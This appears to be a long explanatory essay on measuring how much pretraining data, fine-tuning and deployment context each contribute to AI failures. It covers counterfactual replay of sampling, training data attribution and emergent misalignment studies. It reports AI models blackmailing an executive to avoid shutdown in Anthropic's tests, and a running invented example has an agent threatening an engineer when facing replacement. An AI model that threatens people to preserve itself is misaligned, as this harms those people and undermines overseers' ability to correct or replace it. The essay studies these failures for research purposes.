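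### Whether graded answers express strength or confidence

In many experiments, people rate on a scale how far one thing caused another, and they often choose points in the middle. Defenders of degrees of causation take this as evidence that people think of causes as stronger or weaker. Baron and colleagues suggest that people may choose the middle only because they are unsure whether something was a cause at all.

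Kevin O'Neill and colleagues tested both explanations in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022). They reanalysed data from four studies and found that most answers were close to all or nothing, even on a continuous scale, though some were graded. In their first experiment, people gave more graded answers when they were less confident. Baron and colleagues cite this pattern in support of their view.

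The second experiment suggests otherwise. Confidence still explained some of the variation, but it didn't explain away the effects of the number of possible causes, how they combined or how normal they were. In one scenario, described by Illari and colleagues, businesses dump waste. When more businesses were involved, people rated each as less of a cause without becoming less confident, and some were completely sure that a business was a weak cause. Those people can't have been using a low rating to express doubt about whether the business was a cause.

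The study as a whole therefore supports Illari and colleagues' narrow claim that some graded answers are about strength. It gives less support to their broader claim that degrees are fundamental to how people think about causes, because most answers were categorical. Even if people do think in degrees, there may be no single quantity that they are all tracking.

Another experiment suggests that there is no single right measure. Gerstenberg and Lagnado showed participants teams of three athletes who needed 15 points between them to qualify. Sometimes the first two had done so badly that the third, who could score at most 10, could not save the team. His performance then had no removal effect on the result and came too late to change its probability, but participants still blamed him more if he scored badly than if he scored well. They blamed him less when the result was already certain, but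 only if they had learned that he knew his teammates' scores. Participants were rating responsibility, which may follow different rules from ratings of causes, but their ratings fit neither removal effects nor Spellman's model.

### When the measures disagree

We might try to combine all the measures into one overall ranking. Baron and colleagues argue that this is impossible, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Applied to causes, it concerns four requirements:

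- The method must work whatever the individual measures turn out to be.
- If every measure ranks A above B, so must the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B must depend only on how those two compare, and not on any third cause.
- No single measure may always decide the result.

Arrow showed that when there are at least three things to rank, no method of combining rankings into a complete ranking can meet all of these conditions. Baron and colleagues think the best response is to leave some pairs of causes unranked. But they think an incomplete ranking can't settle who is more responsible, which is what people want degrees of causation for.

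Arrow's theorem applies to rankings that don't record how far apart the items are. Removal effects and solo effects are both in percentage points, so we can average them, and this satisfies all four requirements as stated. In the invented case, the average is 24 for context, 19.5 for tuning and 18 for data. But someone has to choose the weights. If solo effects get nine-tenths of the weight, the order reverses, with 8.4 for data, 6.3 for tuning and 4.8 for context. Nothing about the model determines which weights are right, so we can show that the overall ranking is arbitrary without using the theorem.

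An incomplete ranking can still be useful, because often only one comparison matters. Suppose the company has decided to keep using agents that face replacement and wants to know whether the stories or the gap in safety training matters more. It then needs only the four rows of the table that include the context:

| Measure, among agents facing replacement (invented example) | Data | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
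| Removal effect | 30 | 36 |
| Solo effect | 24 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 27 | 33 |

Tuning is 6 points ahead on all three measures. The measures will always agree in this way when there are only two factors, because removing one leaves the other on its own. The factor that does more harm alone is therefore also the one whose removal does more good. This holds for Sartorio's assassins too, who tie on every measure within each shooting. The conflict appears only when we compare one shooting with the other. Removal effects and solo effects can rank the causes of one outcome differently only if there are at least three causes.

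With all three factors included, no two factors in the invented table keep the same order across the measures. "The situation mattered most" is true of the invented model if it refers to removal effects and false if it refers to solo effects. Without a specified measure, the claim is incomplete, just as a claim without a contrast is.

A ranking is robust if it holds on every reasonable measure, and a robust ranking doesn't need this qualification. But almost no ranking would be robust if every measure counted as reasonable. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, for example, has proposed that a cause matters more the closer it is in time to its effect. By that measure, deployment context would outrank pretraining in every AI failure, whatever experiments showed about failure rates, so it can't show what difference each factor made. A measure used for that purpose should at least depend on how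 the failure rate changes when the factors do, as removal effects, solo effects and Shapley values do.

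## The cause of one incident and the causes of a failure rate

Suppose the invented model, with all three factors present, has just threatened an engineer. The engineer asks whether it would have done so without the stories in its pretraining text. The failure rate is half as high without the stories (30% rather than 60%), but that doesn't establish even a 50% chance that the stories made the difference in this case.

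Imagine 100 occasions on which the model might make a threat, and assume for now that there is a fact about how each would go with the stories and without them. At the two measured rates, 60 occasions would end in a threat with the stories and 30 without them. We can't tell from these rates how many occasions would end in a threat either way.

| Out of 100 occasions (invented example) | Largest possible overlap | No overlap |
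|---|---|---|
| Threat with the stories and without them | 30 | 0 |
| Threat only with the stories | 30 | 60 |
| Threat only without the stories | 0 | 30 |
| No threat either way | 40 | 10 |

Half of the 60 threats would have happened anyway if the overlap is as large as possible, and none would have if there is no overlap. In the second case, the stories cause threats on 60 occasions and prevent them on 30 others. More trials won't show which column is right, because each trial uses only one version of the model.

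### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome which occurred would not have occurred without a given cause. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what data can tell us about it. Let p₁ be the failure rate with the cause and p₀ the rate without it, both from trials that assign the cause at random. If p₁ is at least as high as p₀, then

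(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀) / p₁.

The limits come from the largest and smallest possible overlap in the table above. When the overlap is largest, every failure that would happen without the cause also happens with it, which leaves p₁ − p₀ failures that needed the cause. When the overlap is smallest, more failures needed the cause. If p₁ and p₀ add up to no more than 100%, there may be no overlap, so every failure may have needed it.

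| Factor (invented example) | Rate with all three factors | Rate without this factor | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 60% | 12% | 0.80 to 1 |
| Tuning | 60% | 24% | 0.60 to 1 |
| Data | 60% | 30% | 0.50 to 1 |

The ranges overlap, so the rates don't determine how the causes rank for the single event. Every threat may have depended on the stories, 80% on the situation and 60% on the gap in safety training. The stories would then rank first, although they have the smallest removal effect.

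American courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of a harm. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious. If the risk more than doubles and nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity must be above one half, but it can also be above one half if the risk rises by less. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a British case in which exposure to asbestos at work multiplied the risk of a cancer by only about 1.18. That guarantees only that the probability of necessity is at least 15%. The UK Supreme Court still put full responsibility on the workplace exposure, because it had "materially increased the risk".

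Assuming there is a fact about whether the stories were necessary for this threat, a probability of necessity of 0.8 means we should be 80% confident that they were. It doesn't measure how strong a cause they were. Two causes with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 may both have been necessary, in which case neither was more necessary than the other.

### Factors that never prevent a failure

The range shrinks to a single number if the factor never prevents a failure that would have happened without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Only the arrangement of the 100 occasions with the largest overlap satisfies it, so the probability of necessity equals the lower end of its range, which is 0.80 for context, 0.60 for tuning and 0.50 for data.

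The assumption is plausible for some safeguards. If a filter blocks certain emails after the model has written them, and the model doesn't know about the filter, then removing the filter can't stop a threat from getting through. The assumption is much less plausible for pretraining text, which affects the model's weights throughout. For instance, the extra documents about misbehaving AIs in Tice and colleagues' experiment may have prevented some of the model's bad choices after fine-tuning.

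Tests can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. It is false if the factor lowers the failure rate in any type of scenario. But a factor that raises the rate in every type of scenario may still prevent some failures while causing more than it prevents.

### What the details of a case can add

With better evidence about the case, we can narrow the range without assuming monotonicity. Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit over Mr. A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. From those rates alone, we can conclude only that the probability of necessity is at least 12.5%. But there are also records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 28 died.

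According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it account for all 28 deaths, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed Mr. A. The trial rates were misleading about him because, in this example, terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

A developer's tests are like the trial, and records of how customers use the model are like the records of patients who chose for themselves. Customers don't choose at random which jobs to give an agent, so failure rates from tests alone may be misleading about an incident at a customer's site. Combining the two sources could help, but only if the tests cover the same mix of jobs as the records.

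Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that measured details of the cases can also narrow the range for the probability of necessity. Suppose the agent holds compromising information in half of the invented scenarios. In that half, it makes threats in 100% of trials with the stories and 20% without. In the other half, the rates are 20% and 40%. The averages are still 60% and 30%, but the probability of necessity for the stories now lies between 0.67 and 0.83, instead of between 0.50 and 1. If we know that the agent in the incident held compromising information, the probability is exactly 0.80.

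### Dividing responsibility between two causes

Even under monotonicity, the three probabilities of necessity in the invented case add up to 1.9, so they can't serve as shares. Luo and colleagues propose a way to calculate shares for two causes. Their main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data they use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

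They assume that nothing else distorts these comparisons and that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. The worker must then belong to one of five types: his cancer needed both exposures, either would have been enough, only smoking mattered, only asbestos mattered, or he would have had cancer anyway. They then divide responsibility within each type. In the simplest version, a cause that acted alone gets all the responsibility, two active causes get half each, and neither exposure gets any if the cancer would have happened anyway. Finally, they average these shares over the types, weighting each type by its probability for a worker with this history. Smoking gets 51.77%, asbestos 45.57% and background causes 2.66%.

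The rates don't determine how probable each type is, but under this rule the average is the same for any probabilities that fit the rates. For agents facing replacement in the invented table, and assuming monotonicity, anything from 10% to 50% of the threats may have needed both the stories and the gap in safety training. We can raise that figure without changing the rates by replacing one threat that needed only the stories and one that needed only the gap with one that needed both and one for which either was enough. In both pairs, each factor's responsibility adds up to one threat, so the totals stay the same. The stories get 45% and the gap gets 55%, which are their ordinary Shapley values of 27 and 33 points divided by the failure rate of 60%.

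The percentages depend heavily on the rule. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy than smoking. It assigns 56–57% to asbestos and 40–41% to smoking, which reverses the ranking even though the medical facts are the same. With a different set of rates, in which asbestos alone causes cancer in 4% of workers, asbestos comes first under all four rules they try, including one designed to favour smoking. Unlike the ranking in the real data, that ranking doesn't depend on which of these rules a court prefers. The method covers only two causes so far, because the number of types grows rapidly when a third is added.

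### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, extend the Shapley value to single events with any number of causes. Their version takes account of what happened in the case:

1. Work out which hidden circumstances are consistent with the observed event.
2. Keep those circumstances fixed, replace some of the factors with values drawn from their usual range, and see how the outcome changes.
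3. Average each factor's added effect over every order in which the factors could come in.

Lee and colleagues propose three criteria for a good explanation. Causal admissibility requires that a factor get a value of zero if it could not have affected the outcome in any circumstances consistent with the observations. Explanatory power requires that a factor get a nonzero value whenever some admissible method would give it one. Normality requires that, of two causes with the same harmful effect, the more unusual one get more credit. They prove that their values meet the first and third criteria, but only a weak form of the second that allows exceptions.

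One of their tests used a program that recognises coloured digits. Its training images linked each digit to a typical hue, except that every zero was white. Changing the hue setting doesn't alter white, so it can't affect how the program classifies a zero. Shapley values based on average effects still gave hue some of the credit for zeros. The data determined the counterfactual values only to within a range, and for zeros, the range for hue included the possibility of no credit.

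This is an advantage for explaining one event, but the normality criterion again favors unusual causes, as a journalist would. If nearly every developer used text rich in stories, a value drawn from the usual range would nearly always include them. The stories would then get almost no credit, even for a threat that would not have happened without them. The result is still objective once someone has chosen which developers to count, but an engineer who wants to know what difference the stories made needs another figure.

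### Replaying a run

A developer can restore a model's weights, instructions and tools to their state just before a threat, change one thing and let the model continue, whereas historians can't rerun Waterloo without the Prussians. For an agent, the developer also has to restore its files and the messages it received.

Even if the developer changes nothing, the second run may differ from the first. A separate program called a sampler picks each token (a word or part of a word), and it normally uses new random numbers for each run.

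Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* by saving the state of the random-number generator at each step, which takes little memory. They can then change part of the text and reuse the same random numbers for the rest. Restarting with the initial seed isn't enough, because a rerun that begins partway through the text would use the numbers at the wrong steps.

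In one test, a model wrote a story about a ship's captain called Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up losing everyone she loves. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and replayed the run. The story began the same way, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. In a larger test with two small models and 2,000 questions from real chats, they replaced one token in each answer and let the model continue. The continuations were closer to the original when the researchers reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones.

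A developer can also replay a run with different weights. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) asked what a model would have written if it had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They had no saved random numbers, so they drew numbers that could have produced the original text and gave them to the fine-tuned model. In one example, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Even a change to the weights meant only to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris altered unrelated parts of sentences. Such side effects are another reason to doubt that removing stories from the pretraining text would only ever prevent threats.

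### Why the sampler matters

Both teams use a sampler based on the "Gumbel-max" method. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number to each from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the token with the highest total. Another standard method, inverse transform sampling, divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a single random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. Both methods pick each token with the same probability, so we can't tell them apart by counting outputs. But they can lead to different conclusions about what a particular run would have produced under different conditions.

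To see this in the invented example, pretend that the model picks its whole reply in one step from three options.

| Reply (invented example) | With the stories | Stretch of the line | Without the stories | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person for help | 30% | 0 to 0.30 | 10% | 0 to 0.10 |
| Make a threat | 60% | 0.30 to 0.90 | 30% | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 0.90 to 1 | 60% | 0.40 to 1 |

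With inverse transform sampling, the model makes a threat in both cases only if the random number falls between 0.30 and 0.40. That happens in 10 of 100 runs, so 50 of the 60 threats would not have happened without the stories, and the probability of necessity is 83%. With the Gumbel-max method, the model makes a threat in both cases in about 29 of 100 runs, and the probability of necessity is 52%. Listing "make a threat" first, and changing nothing else, would lower the probability under inverse transform sampling to 50%.

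Gumbel-max sampling tends to preserve the original choice. A different token can replace it only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original's. Chatzi and colleagues give an example in which a model picks "A" when "A" has a 60% chance and "B" has 40%. If a change raises "A" to 70%, the replay must pick "A" again. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) says this method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. In the invented example, removing the stories leaves a 30% chance of a threat in a new run, but about a 48% chance in a replay of a run that ended in a threat. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that whether this tendency is appropriate depends on the application.

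### Whether the missing fact exists

Ravfogel and colleagues stress that a model's probabilities don't determine what it would have written on a particular occasion. Whether there is a further fact that does so depends on how the system picks its tokens:

- **The developer saved the random numbers.** The answer exists, and anyone with the saved state and the altered model can find it by replaying the run.
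- **The system used an ordinary random-number generator, but nobody saved its state.** Such generators follow a fixed rule, so there is still an answer for that sampler. It is unknown, and investigators can usually estimate only how probable each answer is.
- **The random numbers came from a physical process that is itself random.** If nothing determined which number would come up, there may be no fact about which would have come up in other circumstances. Tian and Pearl draw a similar line between fixed but unknown conditions and the intrinsic randomness of quantum mechanics.
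- **Someone asks only about the weights and their probabilities, without specifying a sampler.** No answer exists, because different samplers give different answers and nothing in the question chooses between them.

Most failures of commercial models probably belong to the second group, so the missing fact usually exists but is unknown. That fact is limited, however, because it assumes that the same random numbers would have come up at the same steps. This is a natural convention when the change is to one word, but it is strained when the change is to the pretraining text. A retrained model would also differ because of randomness in training. The answer may even depend on the order in which the sampler lists its tokens, which is unrelated to the suspected cause.

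For most purposes, it is better to report the chance of a threat in the exact scenario of the incident, with and without the factor, because those chances don't depend on which of the two samplers the system uses. The choice of sampler also matters less as the chances approach 0% or 100%. For example, if the agent could have sent its threat only by email, it would not have sent it without an email account, whatever the random numbers were.

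## Estimating how much each training stage contributed

A developer can replay an agent's run in a different situation without changing the agent's weights. But to find out how much a training stage mattered, the developer needs a model with a different training history. The developer can train that model and count its failures, or try to estimate how it would have behaved.

### Skipping a stage

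Training changes a model's weights in a series of small updates, each computed from a batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues define a stage as any set of these updates, and compare the real model with one from a second training run that skips only those updates. The difference in behaviour is a removal effect, and the contrast is a training run in which the stage never happened. Their experiments measure behaviour as the log probability the model assigns to a given answer, so a positive effect means that the stage made the answer more likely.

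Their estimate of this effect, the accountability score, doesn't require the second run:

1. For each update in the stage, take the change it made to the weights and to the training program's record of recent updates, which affects the next ones.
2. Carry this change forward through every later update. A model with slightly different weights would have received slightly different updates from then on, and the method treats each knock-on difference as proportional to the difference so far.
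3. Multiply the change that remains at the end of training by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to its weights.
4. Add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

For example, a model might have a single weight. One update raises it by 1, and each of the next ten updates shrinks what remains of that increase by 10%, leaving about 0.35. If the behaviour measure rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the update's score is about 0.7.

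The fourth step makes the effects of updates within a stage additive, but this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a finding about training. The method estimates how the behaviour would change if one update were slightly weaker and all the others stayed in place, so it misses effects that depend on two updates together.

The true effects of different stages needn't add up to a total either, because the effect of one stage can depend on the stages before it. In *DATE-LM* (2025), fine-tuning on a mixture of true and corrupted facts made models with about 1 billion weights more accurate on the true ones. It didn't do the same for a model with 8 billion weights, which had probably learned most of those facts in pretraining.

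### What the comparison with retraining supports

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores mostly on small image and text classifiers. In one test, they trained a network on 100 handwritten digits, none of them 4s, and inserted a single 4 at the thirtieth update. That update got the highest score for recognising 4s and a slightly negative score for recognising 9s, which look similar. In another test, a run of mislabelled batches got negative scores.

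They also retrained the models with a stage left out and compared the actual effects with the estimates. On the digit tasks, the two correlated at about 0.95 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On harder tasks with three training stages, the correlations varied more:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
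| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Detecting an enlarged heart in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Each figure is a correlation across test examples for a single stage. A high figure means the method can predict which examples that stage affected most. The method could still be wrong about which stage mattered most, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the estimates. Suppose one stage has a true average effect of 2 and another has 3, and the method's estimates are twice the true effects for the first stage and correct for the second. Both correlations would be perfect, but the estimated averages would be 4 and 3, which puts the stages in the wrong order.

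Another experiment gives better support for a ranking. Zhang and colleagues divided the training of the blonde-hair classifier into ten stages and scored each for how much it taught the model to recognise gender, which is correlated with hair colour in those photographs. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the model's measure for gender by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. Both changes were in the direction the scores predicted, which supports the two ends of the ranking but doesn't confirm the order in between.

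None of these experiments skipped the pretraining of a language model. The toxicity detector, for example, started from Google's Gemma 3, which had already been through pretraining, and all its "stages" were parts of the later training. Pretraining is also where the approximation is least reliable. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

½ · L · D² · e^(2ηΛR).

D is the total size of the stage's updates, and R is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. The learning rate η controls how large each update is, Λ measures how fast small differences in the weights can grow, and L measures the curvature that a proportional estimate ignores. Doubling the size of the stage's updates quadruples this limit, and lengthening the later training raises it exponentially. The limit is therefore probably of little use for pretraining, which comes first and usually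 makes most of the updates. The actual error could still be small, but the proof does not guarantee that.

None of this is necessary for the last stage of training if the developer saved a copy of the model just before it. That copy already shows how the model would have behaved without that stage.

### Fine-tuning's activity inside the network

Instead of comparing two training histories, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how active fine-tuning is while a model processes one prompt. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to a running internal state. At every layer, they give the fine-tuned model's current state to the matching layer of the pretrained model as well. What the pretrained layer would add is the pretraining component, and the rest of what the fine-tuned layer adds is the fine-tuning component. They total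 each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and calculate

TuCo = size of fine-tuning total / (size of pretraining total + size of fine-tuning total).

Fine-tuning's score lies between 0 and 1, and pretraining's score is defined as the remainder. If fine-tuning scores 0.4, pretraining gets 0.6 by definition, so the fact that the two add up to 1 doesn't show that the method has divided credit between them.

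An invented example shows how TuCo differs from a removal effect. Suppose the pretrained model alone would add 10 units to its internal state. In the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning adds 4 units, and the pretrained layers, reacting to the altered state, add only 6. Both totals are 10, so fine-tuning doesn't change the final state or the next word, but its TuCo score is 0.4. Nuti and colleagues found a less extreme mismatch in a real model when they put increasing numbers of refusal examples before a harmless question. TuCo rose with the number of examples, while a measure based only on the final states fell at first.

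TuCo is closer to what Sober called a cause's contribution than to the difference the cause made. But it doesn't separate pretraining from fine-tuning as cleanly as physics separates gravity from electricity, because the pretrained layers respond to a state that fine-tuning has already changed. The score also doesn't show the direction of fine-tuning's effect. If a harmful reply has a high TuCo, fine-tuning may have pushed the model towards harm, or it may have pushed away from harm and failed.

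Nuti and colleagues checked that TuCo responds to fine-tuning in plausible ways. TuCo was higher for a randomly chosen chat than for a randomly chosen passage of web text at least 89% of the time in eight of nine models, and 63% of the time in the ninth. Turning the fine-tuning component up or down by as much as a quarter changed the models' stated opinions. Prompts designed to defeat safety training generally lowered TuCo.

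These checks support using TuCo to compare prompts within one model, but not to rank fine-tuning against pretraining as causes of a failure. To see what difference all the fine-tuning made, a developer can run the pretrained model on the same prompt many times and count its harmful replies. That would still be the wrong comparison for the invented case, where the alternative to chat-only safety training is safety training with tools.

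### From stages to training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples, rather than whole stages, changed a model's behaviour. The obvious method is to leave out one example, retrain and see what changes. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls retraining the gold standard for measuring influence, but says it takes too much computation for large networks.

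The best-known substitute is the influence function, which asks how the behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

influence = − b · H⁻¹ · e.

Here b describes how the behaviour changes as the weights change, and e describes how the model's error on that example changes. H describes the curvature of the total error on all the training data, which determines how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the weights. The formula assumes that training has minimised the total error, which is rarely true of a large network. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), practical calculations can also measure something other than the effect of leaving an example out and retraining. Researchers therefore need to test the scores by removing a large group of examples and retraining once.

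*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports such a test on OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. The last fine-tuning stage of the version tested used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The model gave 100 replies to each of 120 such requests, and 7.63% of the replies were harmful.

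The model from before that stage almost never complied, with or without the added instruction, and the later model rarely complied without the instruction. Removing either the training stage or the instruction therefore removes nearly all of the failures, and neither produces many alone. In this real case, fine-tuning and the deployment context nearly tie on both removal effects and solo effects.

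To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless replies. They looked for pairs in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in a similar way. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. When they retrained the model without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, the rate of harmful replies fell to 2.86%. When they kept those pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 1.66%.

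They compared this ranking with two others. One came from a gradient method, which estimates how each pair would change the weights, and the other came from another language model's ratings of how toxic the answers were.

| Pairs removed | Chosen at random | By internal activity | By gradients | By toxicity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78% | 5.13% | 3.75% | 3.48% |
| 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.30% | 3.10% | 3.90% |
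| 30,000 | 6.67% | 2.86% | 5.78% | 3.61% |

A different method performs best in each row. Xiao and Aranguri's error margins reflect the choice of test prompts, not chance differences between training runs, so small gaps between methods mean little. The results for random removal differ by 1.5 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The drop from 7.63% to 2.86% is much larger and is good evidence that the 30,000 pairs mattered as a group. The table is weak evidence about which individual pairs mattered most, and it provides no evidence about whether this stage mattered more than pretraining.

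Researchers sometimes check their rankings without retraining. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. For each harmful reply, they recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and how that state would have to change to begin the reply. They then compared this information with the same information for every training example. On average, at least 98% of the 100 most similar examples were planted ones.

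The planted examples clearly mattered as a group. The models gave harmful replies to at least 99% of test requests with them, and to between 0.5% and 11% without them. But Li and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, so their claim to have found the examples that "causally influence" a reply goes further than their evidence. The method can recognise a planted example, but that doesn't show how much the example mattered. If any 100 of the 250 planted examples would have been enough, no single one made much difference.

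### Which bad advice matters

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as faulty code or wrong medical advice, to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same data doesn't have a comparable effect.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI asked whether all the harmful examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them not about careers, and had another language model judge the replies. The share of misaligned replies rose from under 5% before this fine-tuning to about 45% afterwards.

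Removing a random fifth of the examples and retraining barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs with different starting points and data orders, so chance affects it much less than it would affect the result of a single retraining.

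A model trained only on the low-scoring examples still becomes misaligned, but adding those examples to the rest of the training data lowers the misalignment rate. Their solo effect and removal effect therefore have opposite signs, and whether they make the model worse depends on what else is in the training data. Influence scores for single examples don't reveal such interactions, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

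The examples are also highly redundant, since a random 5% of them was enough to produce about as much misalignment as the full set. Most small groups of examples could be removed without changing the result, like single votes in an 11–0 election, even though the full set caused the misalignment. An investigator who measured only the effect of removing small groups could wrongly conclude that the data hardly mattered.

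Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a program that recognises harmful content could replace influence scores. On an equal mix of good and bad advice, the program separated the two almost perfectly, better than the influence scores did. Yet removing examples by influence score changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing those the program flagged. This is another reason not to treat the recovery of planted examples as a measure of their importance.

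The scores worked best on the model that produced them. When the researchers used scores from Qwen or Llama models to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's training, the choice generally made less difference. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. This doesn't make the ranking of examples subjective, since the model is part of the background conditions. But an investigator who works out which examples mattered in an open model can't assume that the same ones mattered in a commercial one.

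Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples matter more than others. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to have a higher influence score, but choosing examples by those qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence score.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because they may start from different random weights or process the examples in a different order. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common data attribution methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changes. A ranking based on a single training run may therefore be much less precise than it appears.

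*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how the whole range of results over many training runs would change without some data, rather than how one model's behaviour would change. Some examples greatly change how the results are spread without necessarily changing the average. For instance, adding some data might leave the average failure rate at 10% but turn a set of similar models into one in which most are safe and a few are dangerous.

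Chance can also reverse a ranking when the average effects are fairly close. Suppose the invented model's failure rate follows a bell curve across training runs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer trains one version without the stories and another without the gap in safety training. Over many runs, their failure rates would average 30% and 24%. With only one run of each, the developer would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. With 12 runs of each, that would happen about once in 600 attempts.

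With more runs, we can estimate a factor's average effect, but not what difference it made to one particular model. For that, we need to imagine the same training run without the stories, but it is unclear what would count as the same run. Removing the stories may move the other examples into different batches. We could leave gaps in the original batches, fill them with other text or reshuffle everything, and each choice could give a different model. Zhang and colleagues settle this for their own method by specifying which updates to skip. Without such a rule, there is no definite answer to how much the stories changed that particular model.

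### What more computing and access would settle

To fill in the invented table with 12 runs of each version, a developer would need 24 pretraining runs, 12 for each version of the text. It would then fine-tune a copy of each model with each kind of safety training, which takes 48 more runs. It could test the context without any further training by putting the same models in both situations. The evidence about deployment context is therefore likely to be much better than the evidence about pretraining, and the developer could easily mistake the best-measured cause for the most important one.

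Researchers outside the developer have access to fewer of the model weights and training records that these methods need. Xiao and Aranguri say they chose OLMo because no other recent, competitive open model comes with the post-training data and intermediate copies their test needs. TuCo requires both the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights. The accountability score requires records made during training, and an investigator who arrives after an incident may find that nobody kept them. Outsiders therefore usually can't check a company's claim that pretraining was mainly responsible for a failure.

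These problems limit what we can know. The counterfactual question has an answer, and a developer with enough money, records and patience could find it or come close. Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power, because they concern what it means to ask how much each stage contributed.

One problem arises from treating pretraining as a stage to skip, when the useful comparison is with pretraining on other text. Stories about scheming AIs are scattered through the pretraining data, so no separate set of updates corresponds to them. Zhang and colleagues had a small version of this problem when they spread deliberately corrupted images through every batch, and the corruption no longer showed clearly in their scores. They recommend attribution to individual examples in such cases.

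Reinforcement learning also complicates what we mean by a stage's contribution, because the model learns from answers it produced itself. If the developer removed the stories from the pretraining text, the model might give different answers during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for different things. We could hold the later training data fixed, as the accountability score does, or let the new model generate its own. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* takes the second approach and counts the change in later data as part of the effect. Suppose the stories matter mainly because they lead the model to try out threats, which a badly designed reward then reinforces. Holding the later data fixed would train the new model on threats it might never have made, and would make the stories look less important than they were.

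## Why Claude models blackmailed in tests

Anthropic has the weights, training records and computing power that outside investigators lack. In May 2026 it described using them to find out why earlier Claude models blackmailed people in tests. Its researchers trained altered versions of the models, compared their failure rates and named a main cause, so we can check whether the experiments show that this cause mattered most.

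### An agent under pressure

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a model oversaw all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the main scenario, according to a description quoted by software developer Simon Willison, the model learned that the company would soon shut it down and install a replacement less aligned with its values. It also found evidence that the executive behind the shutdown was having an affair, so it could threaten to expose him. In some versions, the model's instructions made serving American interests its main goal.

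Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers deliberately gave the models only two options, failing at their goal or doing harm, and acknowledged that models in real jobs usually have other options.

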